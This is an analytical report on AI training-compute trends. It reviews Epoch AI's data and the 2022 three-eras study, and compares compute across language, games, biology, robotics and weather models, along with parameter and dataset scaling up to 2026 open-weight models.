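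The charts in Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) also use processed data from Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the database and Epoch AI's 2024 growth estimate, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses the database to forecast how many models will pass certain compute levels. Reports that reuse the data tend to leave out its qualifications. For example, when the news site Quartz reported the count of 50 American and 30 Chinese models, it called them "top-tier models", although a model can be notable for its citations or historical importance.

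If Epoch AI has misjudged a model, all of these publications repeat the error, so their agreement is not evidence that Epoch AI was right. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, "AI and compute", is a better check because OpenAI made its own estimates. But the two samples overlap, because Epoch AI credits that analysis as a source of systems to include.

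## The 2022 study that divided the record into three eras

In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They divided the record into an era of slow growth before deep learning, an era of fast growth from about 2010, and a group of unusually large models that formed a separate trend from late 2015. Later data support the first two eras, but the third is much less certain. In a summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues called the three-era division one of their "more speculative contributions".

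### Data and method

The 123 "milestone systems" date from 1952 to early 2022. Sevilla and colleagues selected them with an early version of Epoch AI's notability criteria, which set a threshold of 1,000 citations. They chose papers from 2020 onwards by judgement, because those had not had long to collect citations. They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods. Where a paper gave only the chips used and the training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, well below OpenAI's usual 33%.

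The growth rates come from log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of each system's compute plotted against its publication date. The fitted line is the one with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Every system counts equally, whatever its size, so the line describes the typical milestone system, not the largest one.

Before fitting, Sevilla and colleagues excluded systems whose training compute was more than two standard deviations below the average of their contemporaries on a logarithmic scale. This removed five systems, mostly from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi, and left 118. They kept systems with unusually high compute because they wanted to study models at the limits of scale.

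The researchers used the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals. They drew 1,000 random samples from their data, with some systems appearing more than once and others not at all. They multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, about the size of the disagreement they had found when estimating the same system in two ways, and fitted a line to each sample. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting slopes. It accounts for random error, but not for bias in which systems the researchers found.

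### Growth in each era

The table gives the growth rates, with doubling times converted to yearly factors.

| Group | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | about 20 | about 20 months | 1.5x | 1.3x to 1.8x |
| All models since 2010 | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 4.4x | 3.8x to 5.3x |
| Ordinary models only | 2016–2022 | 63 | 6.0 months | 4.0x | 2.7x to 6.1x |
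| Large-scale models | 2016–2022 | 20 | 10.3 months | 2.2x | 1.5x to 3.0x |

The interval in the top row is based on the ten systems of that era that set a record for compute. About 20 systems over almost six decades is little data, but compute grew by about nine orders of magnitude in that time, so even a few rough estimates are enough to determine the growth rate fairly well.

Growth of 4.4x per year compounds to about 50 million-fold in 12 years. Sevilla and colleagues put the increase at 55 million-fold in one summary and noted that the fastest supercomputer had improved only about 245-fold in the same time. In another summary they gave 10 billion-fold, which probably compares a small system from 2010 with the largest from 2021 and so overstates typical growth.

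The exact start date chosen for the deep-learning era barely affects the estimated doubling time. Many people date the era to AlexNet in 2012, and a fit to the 93 systems from that point gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. Training compute for computer vision and language systems also grew at similar rates when Sevilla and colleagues fitted them separately, doubling every 6.0 and 4.8 months, respectively.

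"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" puts the large-scale models at 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries in its abstract, and at 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion. The figures differ because the gap between the fitted lines for large-scale and ordinary models narrowed, from about 1,000 times when the large-scale line started in 2016 to about 60 times by early 2022.

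### Separating large-scale from ordinary models

Sevilla and colleagues sorted the models by comparing each one's compute with that of systems published within about two years of it. They called a model large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the group's average, again on a logarithmic scale. If one standard deviation were a factor of 30, for example, a model would need about 13 times the average compute to qualify.

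The researchers grouped the models by eye from the chart, then chose 0.76 as the cutoff because it reproduced that grouping, not for any theoretical reason. They acknowledged that more than a dozen models could reasonably go on either side, including the language models Turing NLG and Switch and the image generator DALL-E, so they repeated the analysis with lower cutoffs.

| Cutoff (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
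|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

Lowering the cutoff changes which borderline models count as large-scale, and both groups then appear to grow slightly more slowly. The large-scale group's growth falls from 2.2x to 2.0x per year, a difference well within the statistical error.

This shows that the growth rate is not sensitive to the cutoff, but not that the large-scale models are a separate group. In any bell-shaped set of numbers, about 22% lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. Sevilla and colleagues classed 20 of 83 models as large-scale, or 24%. The same rule would therefore have produced a group of about this size if models had varied around one trend. Evidence for a separate group has to come from elsewhere, such as a visible gap between the groups or a different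 cause behind them.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues interpreted the data since AlexNet in two ways. In the first, all models follow a single trend, with training compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. In the second, which they preferred, the compute used for ordinary models kept growing at a steady pace, while a few companies started a separate line of much larger projects in late 2015. They tested both interpretations by splitting the data at AlphaZero, in December 2017. The table shows doubling times in months, with 95% intervals.

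| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Ordinary | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

In every row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the lines fitted to the two parts don't meet. For all models, the earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one begins at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A single line through all the points spans this drop, so it is flatter than both.

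Ordinary models show almost the same doubling time before and after 2017, 4.5 and 4.2 months, but this supports the preferred reading only weakly. The lines for ordinary models are also separated by a gap of about a factor of five, and all four doubling-time intervals for all models and for ordinary models include 5.7 months. The data are therefore equally consistent with a third possibility, that typical models grew at one constant rate throughout and the differences between the two parts are noise.

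Sevilla and colleagues gave two reasons for their preference. One was that a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. They cited a 2021 note by Alex Lyzhov, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. This is strong evidence against OpenAI's extrapolation but weaker evidence for a separate group of models, because the same pattern would appear if growth had slowed among the largest models in a single trend, or if one developer had briefly used far more compute than everyone else.

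Their other reason was that, from 2016, companies paid far more for some projects than earlier trends would have suggested. Besides the cost estimates for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, they cited an estimate of $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. All the models that set compute records after 2015 came from industry. Sevilla and colleagues conceded that without inside knowledge they couldn't tell whether these projects were a different category or the expensive end of the same one.

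"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" suggests several possible reasons why the large-scale models grew so slowly. One is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when some graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the list price. Another is the difficulty of splitting one model across many machines. Budgets may also have reached a ceiling, and companies may have kept their largest models secret.

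### The influence of AlphaGo

A simpler explanation for the slow growth is that the group began with two extreme outliers. DeepMind published AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of its Go program, in January 2017 and AlphaGo Zero that October. According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), both used more than ten times as much compute as anything before them. No other model reached that scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. High points near the start of a series flatten its trend line. The same points had made OpenAI's trend line steeper because they came at the end of its series.

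In Sevilla and colleagues' data on models that set compute records from 2016 to 2022, leaving out the two AlphaGo systems shortened the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months. It also raised the share of the variation that the trend line explains from 66% to 93%. Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero is low enough that it would put the program below the trend line for large-scale models, probably because the figure leaves out the compute used for self-play.

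Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used the same large-scale group and attributed that group's slow growth mainly to these early outliers. It also pointed out that the difference in growth rates could not last. At 4.0x per year for ordinary models and 2.2x for large-scale ones, the 60-fold gap of early 2022 would close in about seven years, making the typical model as large as the exceptional ones. Epoch AI still concluded that spending on the largest models had grown more slowly than spending on the rest, but with more uncertainty about the future.

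The evidence for a slowdown does not depend on treating some models as a separate group. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, selected only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. A bent line, steep at first and flatter later, fitted these models much better than a straight one. On this account, growth slowed along a single frontier, without a new kind of model emerging. Lohn's selection is sensitive to AlphaGo, because one extreme record excludes every later model with less than a tenth of its compute.

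Later models used far more compute than the slow large-scale trend predicted. The fitted line had reached about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022, and at 2.2x per year it would have reached 1.4 × 10^24 when GPT-4 appeared 13 months later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 14 times that. Its estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times the line's value at that date. Both estimates are uncertain, and the largest model of its time would normally be above the group's average, but GPT-3 had been at only two or three times the line's value. The 10-month doubling time probably resulted from which years and models were in the sample, although companies did begin to fund much larger projects around 2016.

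### Why six months replaced 3.4 months

The larger sample made the 2022 result less dependent on any one project, but it explains little of the difference between that result and OpenAI's doubling time. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they still found a doubling time of 3.7 months.

The later end date mattered more. It added four years in which the largest runs grew far more slowly than OpenAI's trend implied, and it changed the position of the AlphaGo systems in the record. AlphaGo Zero falls near the middle of the period from AlexNet to February 2022, so its high compute raises the whole trend line but barely changes the slope. It also had less influence on the trend as one of 93 systems than as one of 15.

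Separating the large-scale models also lengthens the doubling time in OpenAI's period, from 3.7 to 4.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues argued that either this separation or the longer period was enough to explain the disagreement. The longer period is the safer explanation because it doesn't require treating the large-scale models as a separate group. Over the full period, the doubling time is 5.7 months whether or not those models are included.

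### What Epoch AI kept and dropped

Epoch AI kept the dataset, the log-linear fits, the bootstrap and the change of pace around 2010. Its 2024 update found growth of about 4x per year for notable models, close to the 2022 result. It dropped the large-scale era gradually. *Projecting compute trends*, which Epoch AI published soon after the study, already used only two growth rates, one from before 2010 and one from after. It assumed that the compute of the largest model would keep doubling about every six months for another 8 to 18 years before returning to the pace of Moore's law. It projected about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of 2025.

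In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues reused the term "large-scale" for any model above 10^23 FLOP, whatever its date. A month later, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 cutoff with the simpler top-10 rule for frontier models, partly because outliers affect it less. It also applied the old cutoff to the enlarged database and found growth of 3.7x per year from 2010 to May 2024, compared with 2.3x in its restatement of the 2022 result. The 3.7x figure covers a longer period, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it is much closer to the rate for ordinary models.

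By June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard listed one trend for deep learning and one for the period before it, with no third era.

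## How the largest training runs moved from games to language, and what other fields use

The two models that dominated the start of the supposed third era, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both played Go. Since GPT-3 in 2020, the largest known training runs have all produced language models. The largest published runs for images, video, biology, robotics and weather used two to four orders of magnitude less compute than the largest known language run.

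### Games, 2016 to 2019

The table lists some of the largest systems of the period. Except where noted, the figures are Epoch AI's.

| System | Date | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | Translation | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Go | 1.6 × 10^23 (OpenAI) or 6.5 × 10^20 (Epoch AI) |
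| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | Language tasks | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | Conversation | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | General text | 3.1 × 10^23 |

How long games held the record for the largest training run depends on whether self-play counts. AlphaGo Zero was the largest run from October 2017 until GPT-3 by OpenAI's figure, which includes self-play. By Epoch AI's figures, AlphaGo Zero never held the record, and GNMT, several language models and an image-recognition network held it until AlphaStar took it at the end of October 2019. Meena matched AlphaStar three months later.

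Games could use this much compute early because a simulator produces new training data for as long as the developer keeps machines running. For AlphaStar, Google DeepMind (2019) first trained a network to imitate human players, and this network beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. The company then ran a league in which versions of the program played each other, some mainly to expose the others' weaknesses. In the final league, it trained 12 agents for 44 days on 384 of Google's TPUs. The Register (2019) estimated that this would cost $3.2 million at public cloud prices. Developers of language models soon used as many chips. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on eight GPUs in 2018, but a year later Facebook and the University of Washington used 1,024 to train RoBERTa.

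Training a program on a game, even with this much compute, makes it skilled at only one task, and there is little reason to continue once it beats the best humans. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program had reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, but The Register noted that it coped badly with unfamiliar tactics. After OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch with a fifth of the compute, and it played better than the original. Later game systems used less training compute than AlphaStar. The largest of them in Epoch AI's list is DeepMind's Student of Games, from December 2021, at 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

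Text covers far more tasks than any game, and by 2020 developers could collect hundreds of billions of tokens from the internet. Kaplan and colleagues had just shown that language models improve predictably with scale, which gave developers a reason to pay for larger runs. Commercial products such as ChatGPT followed.

By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, of which 69 were language models and another five combined language with vision. Six months later, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 198 language models out of 221, including 30 that also process images. Models that process language, with or without images, made up about 90% of both counts. That share includes some models of protein sequences, which Rahman and colleagues count as language models because they work the same way.

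### Language models' catch-up and the 2020 kink

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x per year (90% CI: 7.4x to 12.2x) between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024. Training compute for notable models of all kinds grew about 4x per year.

The largest language models did not keep up that pace. Epoch AI took the language models that ranked in the top 10 by compute at release and fitted a line that could bend once. The best fit put the bend in June 2020, days after GPT-3's release, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Compute then grew 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch AI calls this growth range a 90% interval in its main text and an 80% interval in its summary table.

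The bent line fit better than a straight one in 98% of Epoch AI's random resamples, so the slowdown is fairly secure. Its size is less certain, because a line that can also jump at the break fits about equally well and gives growth of 6.7x per year afterwards. A straight line fits the full set of notable language models best, but those models are so scattered that a bend of this size would be hard to detect.

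Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that language models started far below the rest of the field and slowed down when they reached the frontier. The arithmetic is simple:

**growth while catching up = frontier growth × (starting gap)^(1 ÷ years taken)**

Suppose the frontier grows 4x per year, and a field that starts 1,000 times below it catches up in three years. The field must gain 10x per year on the frontier, so its compute must grow 40x per year. Once it reaches the frontier, its growth falls to 4x per year, even if chips improve and budgets rise at the same rate as before.

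The GPT series is an extreme example. Its training compute grew about 130x per year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, mostly because OpenAI began using machines on a scale that other projects had already reached. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on eight GPUs, using 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about a nine-thousandth of its figure for AlphaGo Zero. Two years later, it trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of chips rose only to about 25,000, and compute grew about 4.5x per year. Epoch AI's single trend line through five flagship GPT models gives 10.9x per year, far below the first rate and more than double the second.

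An average that includes the catch-up is therefore a poor basis for forecasts. If compute had kept growing at 9.5x per year after GPT-3, language models in March 2023 would have used about 550 times as much as GPT-3 did. GPT-4, released that month, used about 70 times as much.

### The largest models in other fields

For each field, the next table shows the largest model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's list of notable models as of September 2025. The exception is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, whose estimate is not from that list. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual rule for language models gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

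The last two columns give the gap, in orders of magnitude, to the largest language model at the time and to Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and a year later Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Field | Model | Date | FLOP | Gap at release | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ViT-22B (Google) | February 2023 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
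| Image generation | Parti (Google) | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Video generation | Movie Gen Video (Meta) | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Protein sequences | ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Genomes | Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
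| Robotics | OpenVLA (Stanford and others) | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Weather | Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | July 2023 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The available data on image and video generation models are probably too sparse to show how close these models are to the frontier of training compute. Rahman and colleagues thought several might be near it, but the models' developers seldom publish training details. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo 3 or any Midjourney model.

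Weather forecasting models do use little training compute, and newer models have often used less than older ones. Google DeepMind used 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP for GraphCast in 2023, 8.2 × 10^20 for GenCast in 2024, and 9.6 × 10^21 for FGN in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest models for robot arms and hands typically use about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. Several well-known systems used far less. Helix, which the robot maker Figure AI introduced in February 2025, used 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.03% of the compute of xAI's Grok 3 from the same month. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, used 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP for its π0 model in October 2024 and the same amount for π0.5 six months later.

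Biology is the only one of these fields with a recent measured growth rate. Epoch AI separates protein language models, which learn from sequences in the way GPT-3 learned from text, from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict a particular property. It fitted trends to the models that were in the top four of their group at release:

| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
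| Protein language models | Since May 2021 | 3.7x | 2.0x to 6.0x |
| Specialised protein models | Since May 2022 | 2.2x | 1.1x to 7.4x |

Protein language models and specialised models had both grown faster before. Villalobos and Atanasov describe the same pattern for biology as a whole, with rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterwards. The evidence is thin, because the two trends rest on 18 and 17 models. The order also reverses when the top 10 models are used instead of the top four. Protein language models then grow 2.7x per year and specialised models 4.3x, with intervals that include no growth.

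If the central estimates are right, biology is falling further behind the language frontier, where training compute is growing 5x a year. The gap widens by about a third each year for protein language models and more than doubles each year for specialised models. A larger Epoch AI survey, published in February 2026, covered 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. The largest biology-specific runs in it still used around 10^24 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the frontier.

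### Why the gaps are so large

A shortage of money partly explains why training runs are smaller in biology, where universities produce the vast majority of models. It can't explain the size of AlphaFold 3's run, because Google DeepMind had released Gemini Ultra five months earlier, after a training run about 1,200 times as large. The company could easily have afforded a larger run for AlphaFold 3, so it presumably lacked either suitable data or a reason to expect much benefit.

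A shortage of data is the most convincing explanation for the smaller training runs in robotics. Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, an article for IBM, notes that robotics has no central store of data comparable to the text, images and video online, because someone has to record physical interactions. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, analysed 198 papers and found that robot models improve with more data, parameters and compute, so the smaller runs don't seem to result from scale failing to help. But a developer with too little data can't make full use of a larger cluster, and Epoch AI also concludes that compute is not what limits robotic manipulation.

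In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI judged that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. But Ali Madani, who runs the protein-design company Profluent, told Fortune in 2025 that developers of protein language models are nowhere near exhausting their data. Madani has a commercial interest in that view, though both claims can be true, because raw protein sequences are plentiful while experimentally measured structures and functions are scarce and expensive. This difference would also explain why protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models.

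Weather models have a different limit, because they learn mostly from a few decades of reconstructed global weather and no one can go back and record more. They also don't need huge training runs to be useful. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that AI tools already give state-of-the-art predictions for weather and for the structure and interactions of biological molecules. There is little reason to use a hundred times more compute when a model trained with a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute is already the best available.

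Commercial return is probably the main reason language models are trained with more compute than models in other fields. A company can sell one language model to programmers, students and law firms, whereas a protein or weather model has a much narrower market. Return is a less convincing explanation for video, which has a large market and plenty of data. Undisclosed training runs may account for much of the apparent gap between video and language.

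### General models and the limits of the categories

These comparisons treat language models as a separate field, but the largest ones have taken in images since GPT-4, and many now process audio too. Developers rarely reveal how much training compute goes to each kind of data. If Gemini Ultra counts as a vision model, there is no gap between vision and language in 2023. The categories also overlap in the biology survey, which includes general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 because biologists use them. Its gap of two orders of magnitude therefore applies only to models built specifically for biology.

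Epoch AI's figures for robotics systems also include the compute used to train any pretrained models they use as components. OpenVLA builds on Llama 2-7B, a small language model that Meta trained with 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. About three quarters of OpenVLA's total therefore went into training on text, before any training on robot data.

PaLM-E, a robot model that Google introduced in March 2023, shows how much this rule can matter. It combined Google's language model PaLM with ViT-22B, which together had used about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for PaLM-E. If Epoch AI applied its rule, PaLM-E would be the largest robotics run, with about 25 times the compute of OpenVLA, and would be level with the largest language model runs in the week before GPT-4's release.

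Few robotics developers have followed that route. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics as only weakly tied to frontier models. Robotics laboratories mostly train on their own data and use small vision-language models, which already parse commands well enough. But general models are starting to control robots without robotics training. In tests that Anthropic described in 2026, a chat model on a good run could write and download its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. Estimates of training compute for robotics do not include the compute used to train that model.

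## Parameter counts and training dataset sizes since 2018

The compute used to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so it grows in proportion to each. Until early 2022, most of the growth in compute came from larger models. Since then, it has come mostly from more training data, at least for models whose details are public.

The table covers models from GPT-2 to the largest open-weight models of 2026 (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, and in the newer models they are a small fraction of the total.

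| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | about 0.21 trillion | 140 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
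| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | about 0.77 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 670 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
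| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | – | – | – |

Most of the figures up to Kimi K2 are Epoch AI's. The sizes and token count for V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the compute figure follows from the rule. The mid-2026 revision of *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a study of model designs, identifies Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release at that time. K3's model card gives no token count, so the rule can't be applied to it. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed K3, used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pretraining took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral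 debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained its model for about two months on 4,000 GPUs.

The token counts for GPT-2 and PaLM are Epoch AI's compute figures divided by six times the parameter count. PaLM's token count agrees with the 580 billion words that Epoch AI lists as the model's dataset size, since a token is about three quarters of a word. GPT-2's implies that OpenAI trained it on the same 11 billion tokens about 20 times.

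### From larger models to more data

Dividing compute growth into its two factors shows how completely the emphasis changed.

| Step | Compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 160x | 117x | 1.4x |
| GPT-3 to PaLM | 8x | 3.1x | 2.6x |
| PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B | 15x | 0.75x | 20x |

Kaplan and colleagues gave developers a reason to favor size when they published their scaling laws in 2020. They recommended far more parameters for a given amount of data than later research did. The most extreme example was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced in October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters and about 270 billion training tokens, or one token for every two parameters.

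DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March 2022, showed that this was a poor use of compute. It was trained with slightly less compute than Gopher, which DeepMind had published less than four months earlier, but had a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. DeepMind concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, keeping about 20 tokens per parameter.

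The result took a while to affect published models. Google published PaLM six days after Chinchilla, with a ratio of 1.4 tokens per parameter. BLOOM and GLM-130B, two large open models from the summer of 2022, had ratios of 2 and 3, presumably because their developers had settled the designs before they saw DeepMind's result. In 2023, the ratio was 22 for Meta's LLaMA-65B, 19 for Falcon-180B from Abu Dhabi, and 29 for Llama 2-70B.

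Developers then trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI lists 214 for Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, and 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from that September. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule doesn't explain these ratios, because under that rule a larger model trained on less data would have performed better for the same training compute.

### The cost of serving users

DeepMind's ratio gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model after training. A trained model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it processes, so a larger model needs more compute every time someone uses it. This mattered little when models had few users. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argues that the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 overwhelmed developers and made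 it worthwhile to train smaller models for longer.

Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2-70B, and used about ten times as much compute. The two models are the same size, so the computation needed to serve each token barely changed.

With the compute it used to train Llama 3-70B, Meta could have followed DeepMind's ratio and trained a model with about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been somewhat better, but serving it would have taken 3.3 times as much computation per token. Once users had processed 20 trillion tokens with Llama 3-70B, the compute saved by serving the smaller model would have equalled the compute used to train it. Ten million people each using 5,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 400 days.

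Erdil also attributes the move to smaller models to distillation and reasoning. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, for example on text the larger model generated. Reasoning favors small models because they are faster, and a model that generates ten tokens of reasoning for every token it shows the user has to be fast. Erdil inferred from speeds and prices that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had about 200 billion parameters, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

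Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, partly because developers could switch to DeepMind's ratio only once. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Kimi K3 has more total parameters than GPT-4, but it cost less to use. Kimi (2026) announced a price of $15 per million output tokens, a quarter of what OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4 in December 2024. Better chips and software explain some of the difference, and K3's design explains much of the rest.

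### Total and active parameters

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like most of the largest open-weight models since late 2024. Many of the layers in such a model contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Different tokens go to different experts, so the developer has to store and train all of them, but only the chosen ones add to the computation for a given token. Kimi K3's model card lists 896 experts, of which the router picks 16 for each token. Two further experts process every token.

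DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much the choice of parameter count matters. With active parameters, the rule gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

With total parameters, it gives:

6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The second result is 33 times too high because it assumes that every expert processes every token. V4-Pro has four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but its pretraining took about a quarter as much compute.

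Charts of total parameters have become more misleading because developers have made their models sparser. About a quarter of the parameters were active in xAI's Grok-1, introduced in November 2023, and Databricks' DBRX, introduced four months later, compared with 3–4% in V4-Pro and K3. A developer can therefore raise the total without using more compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about 50% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but K2 took slightly less compute to train.

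The number of training tokens per parameter also depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 22 by total parameters, close to Chinchilla's, and 400 by active parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses active parameters and finds that the ratio has grown 3.1x per year since 2022, to about 20 times DeepMind's recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter. Part of that growth comes from sparser models rather than more data, but the ratio has also risen for dense models. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a dense model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025, has a ratio of 438. DeepMind based its recommendation on dense models, so it may not be the right benchmark for sparse ones.

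### How fast datasets have grown

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7x per year, based on data from 2010 to August 2025. Dataset size here counts each example once, however often the model sees it (Our World in Data, 2026), so it understates training tokens for models like GPT-2. Epoch AI lists some datasets in words and others in tokens, but this changes a value by only about a third and has little effect on a trend this steep.

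The largest recently disclosed datasets are well below this trend. If datasets had grown 3.7x per year from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3-70B, they would have reached about 250 trillion by June 2026. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-235B in April 2025, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro more than a year later. Developers that publish less may have used larger datasets. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI has not confirmed that figure.

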